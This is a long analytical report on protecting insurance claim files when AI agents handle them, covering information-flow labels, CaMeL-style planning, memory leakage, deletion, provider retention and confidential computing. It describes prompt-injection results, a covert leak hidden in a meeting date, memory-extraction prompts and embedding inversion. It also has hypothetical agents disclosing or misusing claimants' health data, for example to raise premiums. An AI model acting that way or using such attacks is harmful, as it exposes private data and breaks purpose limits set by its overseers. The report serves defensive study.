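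Sometimes the planning model needs information from a document to choose the next step. It can open the variable and accept the stricter label, or it can query the isolated model for a yes-or-no answer. FIDES can record that such an answer carries at most one bit of information, and a policy may allow that bit even if it prohibits free text. One bit leaves little room for a hidden instruction, but it can still reveal the whole secret, for example if the question is whether the claimant has a psychiatric diagnosis.

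Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated workplaces. With GPT-4o and no label checks, a basic agent suffered 152 successful attacks. They found no successful attacks against either the basic agent or FIDES when the checks were on. The checks also reduced the percentage of tasks completed, shown here for runs without an attack.

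| Simulated setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks in every setting except travel. Many travel tools were allowed to run on untrusted text, so the checks hardly affected the basic agent, while GPT-4o struggled to use the variables properly. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so more capable models may lose fewer tasks. But in these tests FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, so the figures are weak evidence of how many tasks would be lost under the insurer's reader lists.

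*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents, because the unprotected agent can do anything without asking, whereas companies often require a person to approve risky actions. The paper presents a successor to FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, the successor completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human approval, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

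The successor has no general command for declassifying data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Instead, it asks the user to approve the specific action. An adjuster could approve a letter that draws on the fraud notes without giving the claimant general access to them. However, the policy that Kolluri and colleagues use also lets data go to someone outside its reader list if the agent decided to send it without having read untrusted text. They treat such a disclosure as intentional. If an agent mistakenly attached the wrong claimant's report from a trusted database, the policy could let it through. To prevent this, the insurer would need the stricter setting, in which the reader list always applies.

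CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model, which sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, writes a short program. For a claim, the program might fetch the file, have an isolated model draft a letter and send the letter to the address on record. Text in the file may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step that emails the file elsewhere. The software also tracks which data each value came from and can block a value from being sent to the wrong person. CaMeL is less flexible than FIDES, whose planning model can change its plan after reading a document if it takes on the stricter label.

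Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without it, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and 0.0% with a new version that also tracks data as it passes between agents. The new version completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. In a separate demonstration, a system of individually protected agents still emailed job applicants' details to an outside address, because one agent handled a summary as untrusted data but the next received it as part of its instructions. These tests are good evidence that CaMeL stops attackers from redirecting agents, but all of them ran without rules about who may receive which data, so they do not test whether it keeps a claim file confidential.

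Even with correct labels, FIDES tracks data into messages and other tool inputs but not into the choice of which tool to call. If an agent books a psychiatric assessor only when a report mentions depression, the booking itself reveals something about the claimant. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because preventing such leaks would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that leaks through an agent's choices can be made efficient, and develops a stricter mathematical guarantee that covers them. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES's tracking missed 23 of 40 flows of this kind, while NeuroTaint missed three.

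### Rules inside the database

If the claim files are in a database, software can track individual rows exactly before any of them reach a model. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes Data Flow Control, in which an administrator writes rules about how a query may combine rows and the database enforces them. One example rule prevents a school from hiding differences between ethnic groups in its published statistics. For each result, the software counts the ethnicities of the students whose data went into it, and stops the query if there is more than one. An AI vendor could similarly require every result sent to the drafting service to come from a single claim.

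The rules rely on provenance, a record of which input rows produced each output row. Suppose a query joins row *a* to rows *b₁* and *b₂*, then adds up the results. The provenance of the total is *a·b₁ + a·b₂*, where multiplication stands for joining rows and addition for combining the joined results. The database might instead add up the *b* rows first, which would give the same answer but record the provenance as *a·(b₁ + b₂)*. The rules always use the expanded form, so that whether a query breaks a rule doesn't depend on how the database runs it.

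Recording full provenance can slow a query severely. The software avoids this by rewriting each query to calculate only what it needs to check the rule, such as the number of different claims. A later version of the system, described in *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026), added almost no running time on five database engines. In a comparison with language models that checked the same rules, it was correct and far faster. Rules can also refer to other records. For example, a hospital could let a physician view patients' profiles and health records separately, but allow a query to join them only where a consent record exists.

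Summers and Wu's system enforces rules on one query at a time. They leave rules about an agent's sequence of steps to future work. An agent could therefore fetch two claims with two permitted queries and combine them in its context. To prevent that, the vendor would have to label the results as they left the database and track them as FIDES does.

### Content that everyone may see

An AI assistant commonly retrieves documents that its user is allowed to read. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, argues that the user's permission is the wrong test when someone else will receive the output. In the paper's demonstration, an outsider who could only send an email learned a project's confidential revenue. The assistant drafted a reply suggesting a meeting on 7 May, a date that stood for $7 million. The user saw nothing odd and approved the reply.

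Bhatt and colleagues' rule is that everyone in an exchange, including people copied on an email, must have permission to read any document the assistant retrieves for it. If someone lacks permission, the assistant must get the user's explicit consent to use the document, or leave it out if it sends messages without review. They apply the same principle to fine-tuned models, and report that Microsoft has deployed the fine-tuning part.

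Under this rule, a reply to a claimant could draw on the claimant's own medical report and the terms of the policy, but not on the fraud notes or anyone else's file. The excluded text never enters the context, so the model can't reveal it in any form. This is simpler than tracking labels and, for confidentiality, probably safer. But good letters sometimes depend on excluded material. If the fraud notes explain why the insurer wants a second estimate, the adjuster would have to tell the assistant to request one. Asking the adjuster for consent to use a particular document is a better safeguard than asking for approval of a finished draft, because the adjuster can see what the assistant intends to draw on.

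Bhatt and colleagues claim that disguised messages like the one about 7 May can also defeat CaMeL's data rules. This is a fair objection to filters that search for sensitive wording, but it is less convincing against a rule that labels the whole reply by its sources, because the suggested date would carry the same restriction as the revenue figure.

The rule still controls only who sees the data, not what they use it for. An employee with permission to read every claim could use the same assistant to gather test cases for a new product. The rule also depends on correct permissions, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that permissions may be wrong. They cite a 2024 report that Microsoft Copilot customers had found the assistant could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. If an administrator mistakenly opened a folder of medical reports to all staff, the rule would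 treat those reports as suitable for any exchange between employees.

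## Do limits on use hold in an agent's memory?

An agent with a memory can use what it learned in one task months later in another. A limit on the use of a claim file therefore holds only if it also covers the notes the agent made from the file. Most current memory systems store such notes without the limits on their source. Recent research systems fix much of this by recording where each note came from.

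### How a note loses its limits

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how memory tools such as the open-source product Mem0 store and reuse information. When new messages arrive, the software finds related memories and passes both to a language model. The model selects what to keep and writes it as short facts, corrections to older facts or a summary of the session. The software then turns each memory into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a later request, it retrieves the memories whose embeddings are closest to the request's. The model reads these memories and may write new ones based on them.

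Suppose the vendor's agent reads a doctor's report while drafting a reply on claim 4417 and saves a note that the claimant has multiple sclerosis. Months later, the insurer uses the same agent to help price the claimant's renewal. A search of the agent's memory returns the note because it concerns the same person's health. The agent then suggests a higher premium, without anyone having attacked the system or reopened the claim file.

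When the model writes a note about a claim file, the limits on the file's use are lost unless the software also copies over the tag with the file's owner, purpose and deletion date. Searches of the agent's memory then rank notes by meaning, regardless of permitted purpose.

Information can outlast its deletion date even if the vendor deletes every memory after 30 days. A file that arrives on 1 March must be deleted by 31 March. A note written from it on 20 March would last until 19 April, and a summary written from the note on 15 April would last until 15 May. If the agent kept writing new records from old ones, an illness mentioned in the file could stay in memory indefinitely, even though no record was ever more than 30 days old.

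### Leaks from one task to another

Without such tags, the limit depends on the model's judgement about which memories suit the task. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested that judgement with ten invented people, who had an average of 147 personal details and 45 tasks each, such as applying for a bank loan. The model received all of a person's memories with each task, and another model checked which details its message revealed. GPT-5 had labelled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task under three simulated attitudes to privacy, and the test counted only the cases where all three led to the same label.

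Over five attempts at each task, the share of details that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also included only 44% of the details its tasks required, compared with 58% for Qwen. Telling models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

Small risks of disclosure add up as an agent is used more. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when it attempted each of the 40 five times. If a model reveals a detail with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% risk per letter, the chance of at least one disclosure in 200 letters would be 87%.

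These models are now old. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also reports that many labels are missing from the released dataset, which makes the results hard to reproduce. But a newer benchmark, *HEAMS* (2026), also found frequent leaks. It compared memory systems on 729 tasks, counting the personal details each system wrongly disclosed and those it properly included.

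| Memory system | Forbidden details disclosed (%) | Permitted details included (%) | Answers both helpful and free of leaks (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No memory | 1.2 | 26.5 | 33.2 |
| All memories in the context | 50.8 | 96.5 | 29.1 |
| Mem0 | 50.2 | 84.6 | 22.8 |
| Letta | 45.5 | 78.3 | 23.2 |
| HippoRAG | 53.3 | 96.1 | 26.8 |
| MilaMem | 35.3 | 63.1 | 30.9 |
| MilaMem, recalling only what the task needs | 16.7 | 57.5 | 46.0 |

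An agent with no memory gave more answers that were both helpful and free of leaks than one using Mem0, Letta or HippoRAG. An agent whose recall was restricted to what the task needs gave the most such answers, but it still disclosed a sixth of the forbidden details. The vendor's changes to the model may make leaks more likely. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful, on harmless data, can weaken its ability to tell which memories it should share.

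Both benchmarks count what a model discloses, so they would miss much of the harm in the pricing example. The agent could raise the premium because of the illness without mentioning it. That would violate the insurer's purpose limit even though nobody would learn anything new about the claimant.

### Leaks from one user to another

If several clients share one memory, an outsider may be able to read it through the agent. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on a hospital-records agent and a shopping agent, each with 200 past requests in its memory. Both agents retrieve the few stored requests most similar to a new one and use them as examples. The attacker claims to have lost the earlier examples and asks the agent to output them as part of its normal work, for example by typing them into a shop's search box.

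With 30 such prompts, the attack extracted 50 past requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Increasing the hospital agent's memory from 50 to 500 records less than doubled the number extracted, from 31 to 59, partly because each prompt could expose at most four records.

The agents in this test did not separate one user's records from another's. A vendor could block this direct route by giving each insurer its own store, but *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack through the external tools an agent calls. The attack uses the agent's memory to persist between sessions and extracts stored records through the agent's exchanges with the tool. It recovered up to 80% of records when there was no limit on the user requests that could trigger it, and 47% with 20 requests. The vendor would therefore also have to check what the agent sends to each tool, as FIDES does.

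Separate stores are also impractical when colleagues need a common memory. *GateMem* (2026) simulates shared assistants in hospitals, offices, schools and households, where, for example, a patient's relative may learn the time of an appointment but not a test result. Its 2,218 questions test whether an assistant helps authorised people, refuses others and stops using deleted information. None of the systems tested did all three well.

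### Recovering text from embeddings

If a vendor deletes a note's text but keeps its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, an attacker can partly reconstruct the text with a program such as Vec2Text. The program guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and revises the guess to bring the two closer. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) applied Vec2Text to embeddings that a database had supposedly deleted. Such databases often only mark an entry as deleted, to keep searches fast. After the researchers deleted 500 entries from ChromaDB, a popular product, its normal interface no longer returned them, but all 500 were still in the files on disk.

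The program recovered 26% of the people's names and 46% of the places from the embeddings of 98 short biographies. It recovered half of the patients' surnames from synthetic clinical records, but almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which are full of doctors' shorthand. A claim file probably falls between these cases, since an agent's notes are usually plain sentences but a doctor's report may not be. Attackers can also keep a stolen copy until better programs appear.

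Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. This reduced recovery to zero in their tests, but the method fails if the key still exists. Deleting a key from an ordinary database can leave it readable on disk, so they advise keeping keys in dedicated hardware.

### What a deletion must reach

To remove the claimant's illness from the agent's memory, the vendor must find more than the original report. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), removal covers the stored data, everything derived from it and anything that could restore it. For one fact in one claim file, that could mean all of the following.

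| Copy or derivative | What a deletion must do | What an ordinary deletion can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claim file and conversation log | Erase them by claim number | Database remnants and backups |
| Facts and summaries | Find every note the model wrote after seeing the file | Paraphrases without a claim number |
| Embeddings | Remove them from the index files or destroy their key | Entries the database only marked as deleted |
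| Later notes based on a summary | Follow the links through each generation of notes | Notes written long after the file was deleted |
| The memory tool's own history | Erase old versions as well as the current one | Text kept so that users can undo changes |
| Messages to other agents | Repeat the deletion in each agent's memory | Agents that another company runs |

Xu and colleagues point out that an outside company's confirmation doesn't prove that it has deleted its copies. Removing a fact from a model's weights isn't enough, because the agent can look it up again. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), access to memory improved five of six models' answers about material they had supposedly forgotten.

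### What current products delete

The deletion controls in popular chatbots remove only some of these copies. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows Microsoft's Copilot using a fact after the user had removed it from "Saved memories" and Copilot had said it would not retain it. The fact was still in the original conversation. Google's Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies to them remain and may reveal the same information. ChatGPT users can delete a saved memory or a whole conversation, but not a single prompt.

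Asking an agent to forget something works even less well. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed 135 such requests in long synthetic conversations and tested six memory systems. Each conversation was paired with a copy that lacked the requests, so that a system could not score well by never having stored the fact. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information, even under attack, keep unrelated memories, and still be able to learn similar facts.

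No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none. The standard is strict, since one wrong answer fails a request, but the separate scores were also poor. Mem0 forgot between 9% and 17% of the facts it should have forgotten, depending on the model. Most of the systems could not turn a user's request into a deletion, and the simplest one stored the request as another memory. LangMem could delete memories, but with one model it also erased facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address.

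An explicit delete command is more reliable than a request in conversation, but it can still leave copies behind. Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 six messages, two of which contained secrets, then searched for the resulting memories and deleted them. The secrets no longer appeared in any active memory, but all of them remained in files on disk, partly because Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history file.

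### Deleting everything derived from a file

In June 2026, Lahjouji and Colaco found that none of the mechanisms they surveyed could delete data already written to an agent's memory or search index. At least two later systems can delete such data within a single memory store.

Ohrimenko's DeLLM records which earlier messages the model saw each time it wrote a reply. When the user deletes a message, the software uses this record to delete every reply that depended on it, directly or through other replies. To limit these dependencies, DeLLM shows the model at most five relevant past messages at a time. In one test with invented personal facts, the model answered 100% of questions about the facts chosen for deletion before they were deleted and 2.5% afterwards, while its answers about other facts were unaffected. An ordinary assistant with memory still answered at least 96% after being asked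 to forget the same facts.

DeLLM doesn't link separate messages from the user that reveal the same fact. A claimant's illness might appear in both a doctor's report and a pharmacy receipt, and deleting the report would leave the receipt. This matters less for the insurer's clause, which requires deleting the whole file.

LinEra, the system that Ameur and colleagues propose, also reaches backups. It encrypts every memory and makes each note's key depend on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it. In simplified form, for a note written from a report and a letter:

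key(note) = H(key(report), key(letter), the note's own secret value)

Nobody can compute the function H without all of its inputs. To forget the report, the software changes its master secret so that it can never produce the report's key again. It then can't produce the note's key either, or the key to any summary based on the note. Every copy, including those in backups, becomes unreadable without the software having to find it.

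Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, deleted the messages that contained them, and gave an attacker all the files and current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion and none with LinEra. When each memory had its own unrelated key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied details from the deleted messages into other notes.

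LinEra's drawback is that it also deletes notes that merely came from the same context as the forgotten message. If a note depends on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the note's chance of surviving is about (1 − *p*)*ᶠ*. With 1% of messages deleted, that chance is 96% for a note based on four messages but only 37% for one based on 100. Deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the model's notes when it summarized whole sessions and also read older summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. Its answers were also better with the four-message approach, even before any deletion. In both cases, rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages restored the quality of its answers.

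An AI vendor could therefore lose fewer notes by having the agent write notes from one claim at a time, so that deleting a file would remove only that claim's notes. Guessing which messages mattered to each note would also preserve more notes, but in the same tests this revealed the subject of 13 of the 71 secrets.

LinEra protects against someone who steals the storage after the deletion, but not against a vendor that secretly saved the old master secret. It also doesn't cover text that has left the store, such as a message to another company's agent. An honest vendor now has the technical means to meet the duty to delete within its own memory store, but not yet in all the places an agent may send a claimant's data.

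### Separate stores and expiry dates

Storing an agent's memories separately can prevent some misuse before any deletion is due. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, study dividing an assistant's memories by subject. But this does not reliably separate them by purpose, because a claimant's illness would be filed under health whether the agent was drafting a reply or setting a price. The vendor could instead keep a separate store for each client and purpose, and block the pricing agent from reading notes made while drafting replies. That would prevent the misuse in the pricing example without relying on the model's judgement, unless another agent passed the information on.

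Where tasks must share a store, the software could combine the limits on a note's sources, as FIDES combines lists of readers. It would then apply the earliest deletion date. The note of 20 March and the summary of 15 April would both be due for deletion on 31 March, so the agent could not write the summary. This method requires a complete record of the model's inputs.

Many systems described as forgetting only make data harder to retrieve. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the most common method is to make older memories less likely to appear in searches, but they stay in storage and the right query can still find them. Some tools also keep old versions for auditing, including one described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) that hides outdated memories from normal searches but retains the full history. An audit record can avoid this conflict between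 auditing and deletion if it stores identifiers and dates instead of the text, though even LinEra's records reveal that a deleted item existed and how many notes came from it.

Automatic expiry is particularly important for claimants. A chatbot's memory controls serve the account holder, but a claimant has no account with the vendor and may not know that the vendor's agent keeps notes. To have the notes deleted, the claimant would have to ask the insurer, which would have to ask the vendor.

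## Can the provider be kept from retaining or reusing what it receives?

Labels and deletion software on a model provider's computers protect the insurer only if the provider runs them honestly. Many business customers therefore ask the provider to promise to store nothing. A newer approach, confidential computing, uses hardware that shows customers which software is handling their data. It can give good evidence that a provider isn't keeping or training on a claim file if outsiders can inspect the software.

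### What zero retention leaves out

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises zero-retention customers that it will store no prompts or replies after answering and that its staff can't review them. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide which customers qualify. OpenAI's consumer plans are excluded, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

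Providers keep some records even for customers who qualify. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may store prompts and replies when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Some product features also need storage, and an earlier version of Anthropic's help article on zero retention listed several. Anthropic kept files uploaded for repeated use until the customer deleted them. When a customer requested answers in a fixed format, Anthropic stored the description of the format for up to 24 hours, but not the prompt or the answer. For prompt caching, it temporarily stored hashed versions of prompts, which let it recognise a repeated prompt without keeping the text. At OpenAI, stored conversations, batch jobs and searchable document stores have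 their own retention rules, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. A vendor with a zero-retention agreement could therefore still leave claim files on the provider's servers by using a feature that stores them.

Customers can't easily tell whether the provider is keeping its promise. Anthropic's customers can look up their retention period on a settings page, which confirms that the agreement applies to their account. But the page can't show what happens on Anthropic's servers, and a reply looks the same whether or not the provider has saved a copy. The insurer can't see the settings page, because the account belongs to the vendor.

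### Why Nvidia, Palantir and others restricted outside models

A provider can also change its terms, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it introduced the 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. Anthropic said it did this because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. It also said that only a small group of approved reviewers could read retained conversations, generally after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log would record each access.

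Many businesses declined to use the first of these models, Claude Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

*Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* (The Information, September 2026) reported that large companies were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of outside models because they feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) gives the details. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a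 US government contractor, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention before it would offer Anthropic's models to its customers.

The Information relied on people familiar with the matter, and none of the companies responded immediately to Reuters. The report is good evidence that large customers were worried, but much weaker evidence that either lab had misused their data. It mentions claims that OpenAI may have trained on user data to help solve a mathematical problem. Both labs say they do not train on business customers' data by default, though they collect anonymised metadata to improve their products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, the labs do not train on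 this metadata, but its exact contents are hard to find out.

Palantir's demand for an irrevocable guarantee makes sense after the June change. The guarantee would make it a breach of contract for Anthropic to start keeping data, but Palantir would still have to trust Anthropic's account of what it stored.

### Moving the logs to the customer

Anthropic responded to the objections with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the monitoring logs in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. The scheme entered public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*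 that the flags contain no prompts or replies, that staff at Anthropic and its cloud partners can't review the conversations, and that Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on them.

OpenAI has a similar scheme, Private Safety Processing. Customers can store the data themselves or leave it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys they control, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. It began introducing the system on 22 September 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

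These schemes reduce the number of people who can read a claim file. But the DeepLearning.AI article points out that keeping data from a company's employees is different from keeping it from the company's systems. The monitoring software, which the provider wrote, has to decrypt the logs to search them, wherever they are stored. When the article appeared in August 2026, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

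Moving the logs also gives the vendor another copy to delete. If the vendor's agent sends a claim file to the model on day 20 and the monitoring system needs 30 days of logs, the file will stay in the vendor's cloud account until day 50, well past the insurer's deadline. The insurer would have to allow an exception for safety logs, or the vendor would have to use a model that doesn't require them.

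### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects stored files and network traffic, but software usually has to decrypt them before use, and an administrator with enough access can then read them. A service built on confidential computing could handle a claim file as follows.

1. The processor sets aside an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. It encrypts the memory there, so neither the machine's operating system nor its administrators can read it. Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to those as well, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains.
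2. The hardware measures the software that it loads into this area. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, called an attestation. The signing key is built into the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for it.
4. The vendor's software checks the signature and looks up the measurement in a public log of the provider's software releases. If the measurement is missing, it sends nothing.
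5. If the checks succeed, the vendor's software releases the key that decrypts the claim file, in a form that only the isolated area can open.

In simplified form, the attestation is:

attestation = Sign(chip's secret key; H(software), K, *n*)

H(software) is the measurement. K is a public encryption key created inside the isolated area, and the matching private key never leaves that area. The vendor encrypts the file's key with K, so the provider can't divert the file to another machine after passing the check. The vendor also chooses a random number *n* for this request, which stops the provider from replaying an old attestation.

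Without the public log, a provider could run unmodified software for most customers and a modified version for one. If every customer's software accepts only measurements in the same log, the provider has to publish the modified version where researchers might notice it.

The same process can protect the provider's model. In Red Hat's design, the model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights only after attestation succeeds, so a cloud company could run the model but not copy it. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, also treats protecting the customer's data and protecting the model as two parts of one problem.

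### What Apple and Google let outsiders inspect

Apple and Google already use sealed processing for consumer AI features. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the software images its servers run and records their measurements in a public log, and a user's device refuses to send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. Researchers can run the images in a virtual server on a Mac and read the source code of some security-critical parts, so they can look for a function that saves users' requests. They have to examine the rest as compiled code, which is slower than reading source code.

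Outsiders can inspect much less of Google's Private AI Compute than of Apple's design. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes an open system of this type, describes Google's privacy claims as difficult to verify because the software is closed-source and Google provides no compiled program to inspect. Google may still be protecting the data just as well. *OpenPcc* calls Apple's design the current state of the art.

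An AI vendor could not rent either service as a model for drafting letters. The closest equivalent for business customers is Private Inference, which OpenAI began testing with a small group of them on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and replies stay encrypted while they are processed on isolated, attested hardware. The insurer would benefit most if OpenAI also let outsiders examine the attested software, as Apple does.

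### What attestation proves

An attestation identifies the program that handles a claim file, but does not certify that the program behaves well. If a provider wrote a program that copied every file to a training store, the chip would measure and sign it as usual. The customer therefore needs someone independent to inspect what the measured program does. Inspectors who read the source code must also be able to build the program from it and get the same measurement, or they can't be sure they read the right code.

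If they find that the program can't store a claim file or send it anywhere except back to the vendor, the insurer has strong evidence that the provider is obeying two of its limits. The provider can't train on a file it can't read or keep, and it has no copy to delete after 30 days. This is a large improvement on zero retention, where the insurer must take the provider's word for both.

Compliance with the limit on purpose is harder to prove. A sealed service answers whatever request it receives, so a vendor's employee could send it a claim file and ask how likely the claimant is to accept a low offer. The vendor would have broken the clause even though the provider kept nothing and the attestation was valid.

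The vendor could reduce this risk by putting its drafting service inside a sealed area too. The attested program could contain a fixed instruction to draft a reply, check that the claim was open and send the draft only to the assigned adjuster. The insurer could then release each file's key only to that program. Park and Sandhu left open how a customer could trust the software that checks usage on someone else's computers, and attestation is a plausible answer. But attestation would cover only what happens inside the sealed area, not what people do with the finished draft.

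Safety monitoring makes it harder to keep the provider from retaining data, because some information has to leave the sealed area. If the monitoring software can attach one of 16 labels to each conversation, each label carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. That is far too little to copy a medical report, but a label such as "fraud" would still reveal something about a claim. An inspector would need to check what triggers each label and how often the software can send one.

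Software updates are another difficulty. Each release has a new measurement, so if a provider updates its service every week, inspectors have to keep up, or customers will accept releases that nobody outside the company has examined. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists updates among the open problems, along with security incidents and users' appeals. Tetali still argues that these technologies give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that auditors can check those guarantees.

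Customers must still trust the hardware manufacturer, the outside companies that operate parts of the network and the abuse-monitoring systems, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The provider or its cloud company also has physical access to the servers, and someone with that access can sometimes defeat their protections.

### Computing on encrypted data

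Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the provider's hardware with the contents of a claim file, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Given Enc(*a*) and Enc(*b*), the encrypted forms of two numbers, the provider can compute an encrypted form of *a* + *b* or *a* × *b*. A language model's computation is mostly addition and multiplication, so in principle the provider could produce an encrypted reply that only the vendor could read.

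Calculating on encrypted data is still far too slow for large models. Each encrypted number is much bigger than the original, and each calculation adds a little random noise, which the computer must periodically remove in a slow refreshing step. Operations other than addition and multiplication need approximations that add more work. Researchers have run small language models this way, but the calculations typically take thousands of times longer than on readable data. At a slowdown of 1,000 times, a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. Confidential computing is much faster because the chip decrypts the data inside the isolated area and calculates on it normally.

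Homomorphic encryption would also prevent the provider from checking requests for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they need some monitoring across requests for their most capable models, so they might not offer such encryption for those models even if it required little extra compute.

### Court orders and human reviewers

A court can prevent a provider from deleting data it intended to delete. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. In October the court lifted the duty to preserve new chats, effective 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already preserved. OpenAI also had to hand over 20 million user chats in the suit, as the LessWrong essay notes.

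OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers, because it had never stored their data. This is the best argument for not storing data. A 30-day deletion promise usually has an exception for legal duties, so a claim file logged in May 2025 could have remained on OpenAI's servers for months without any breach of contract. A court might also be able to obtain logs held in a customer's own cloud account. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company has addressed whether a court could do so in a suit against the AI provider.

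A sealed service would give customers some warning if a court ordered a provider to start recording their requests. The provider would have to install different software, which would have a different measurement. Customers' systems would refuse to connect until the new version appeared in the public log, where inspectors could find the recording function.

In another lawsuit, a proposed class action filed in September 2026, two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about how private their conversations were. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegations are unproven and concern ChatGPT users, not business customers with zero-retention agreements. They matter to the insurer mainly because an adjuster might paste a claim file into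 a personal account, where none of the vendor's agreements would apply. The insurer can reduce that risk by blocking personal chatbot accounts on its work computers.

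## What does a model keep of the data it was trained on?

Sealed processing can keep claim files out of a provider's training sets. If a vendor trains on the files anyway, the model may later reproduce some of their text, and it will probably also learn things from them that it never repeats word for word. Researchers can measure the copying fairly well. The insurer's ban on training also covers the rest of what the model learns, but that is much harder to trace to particular files.

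### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a passage if its weights encode that specific text, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Extraction means prompting the model to output a memorized passage. People fail to extract some memorized text, whatever prompts they try.

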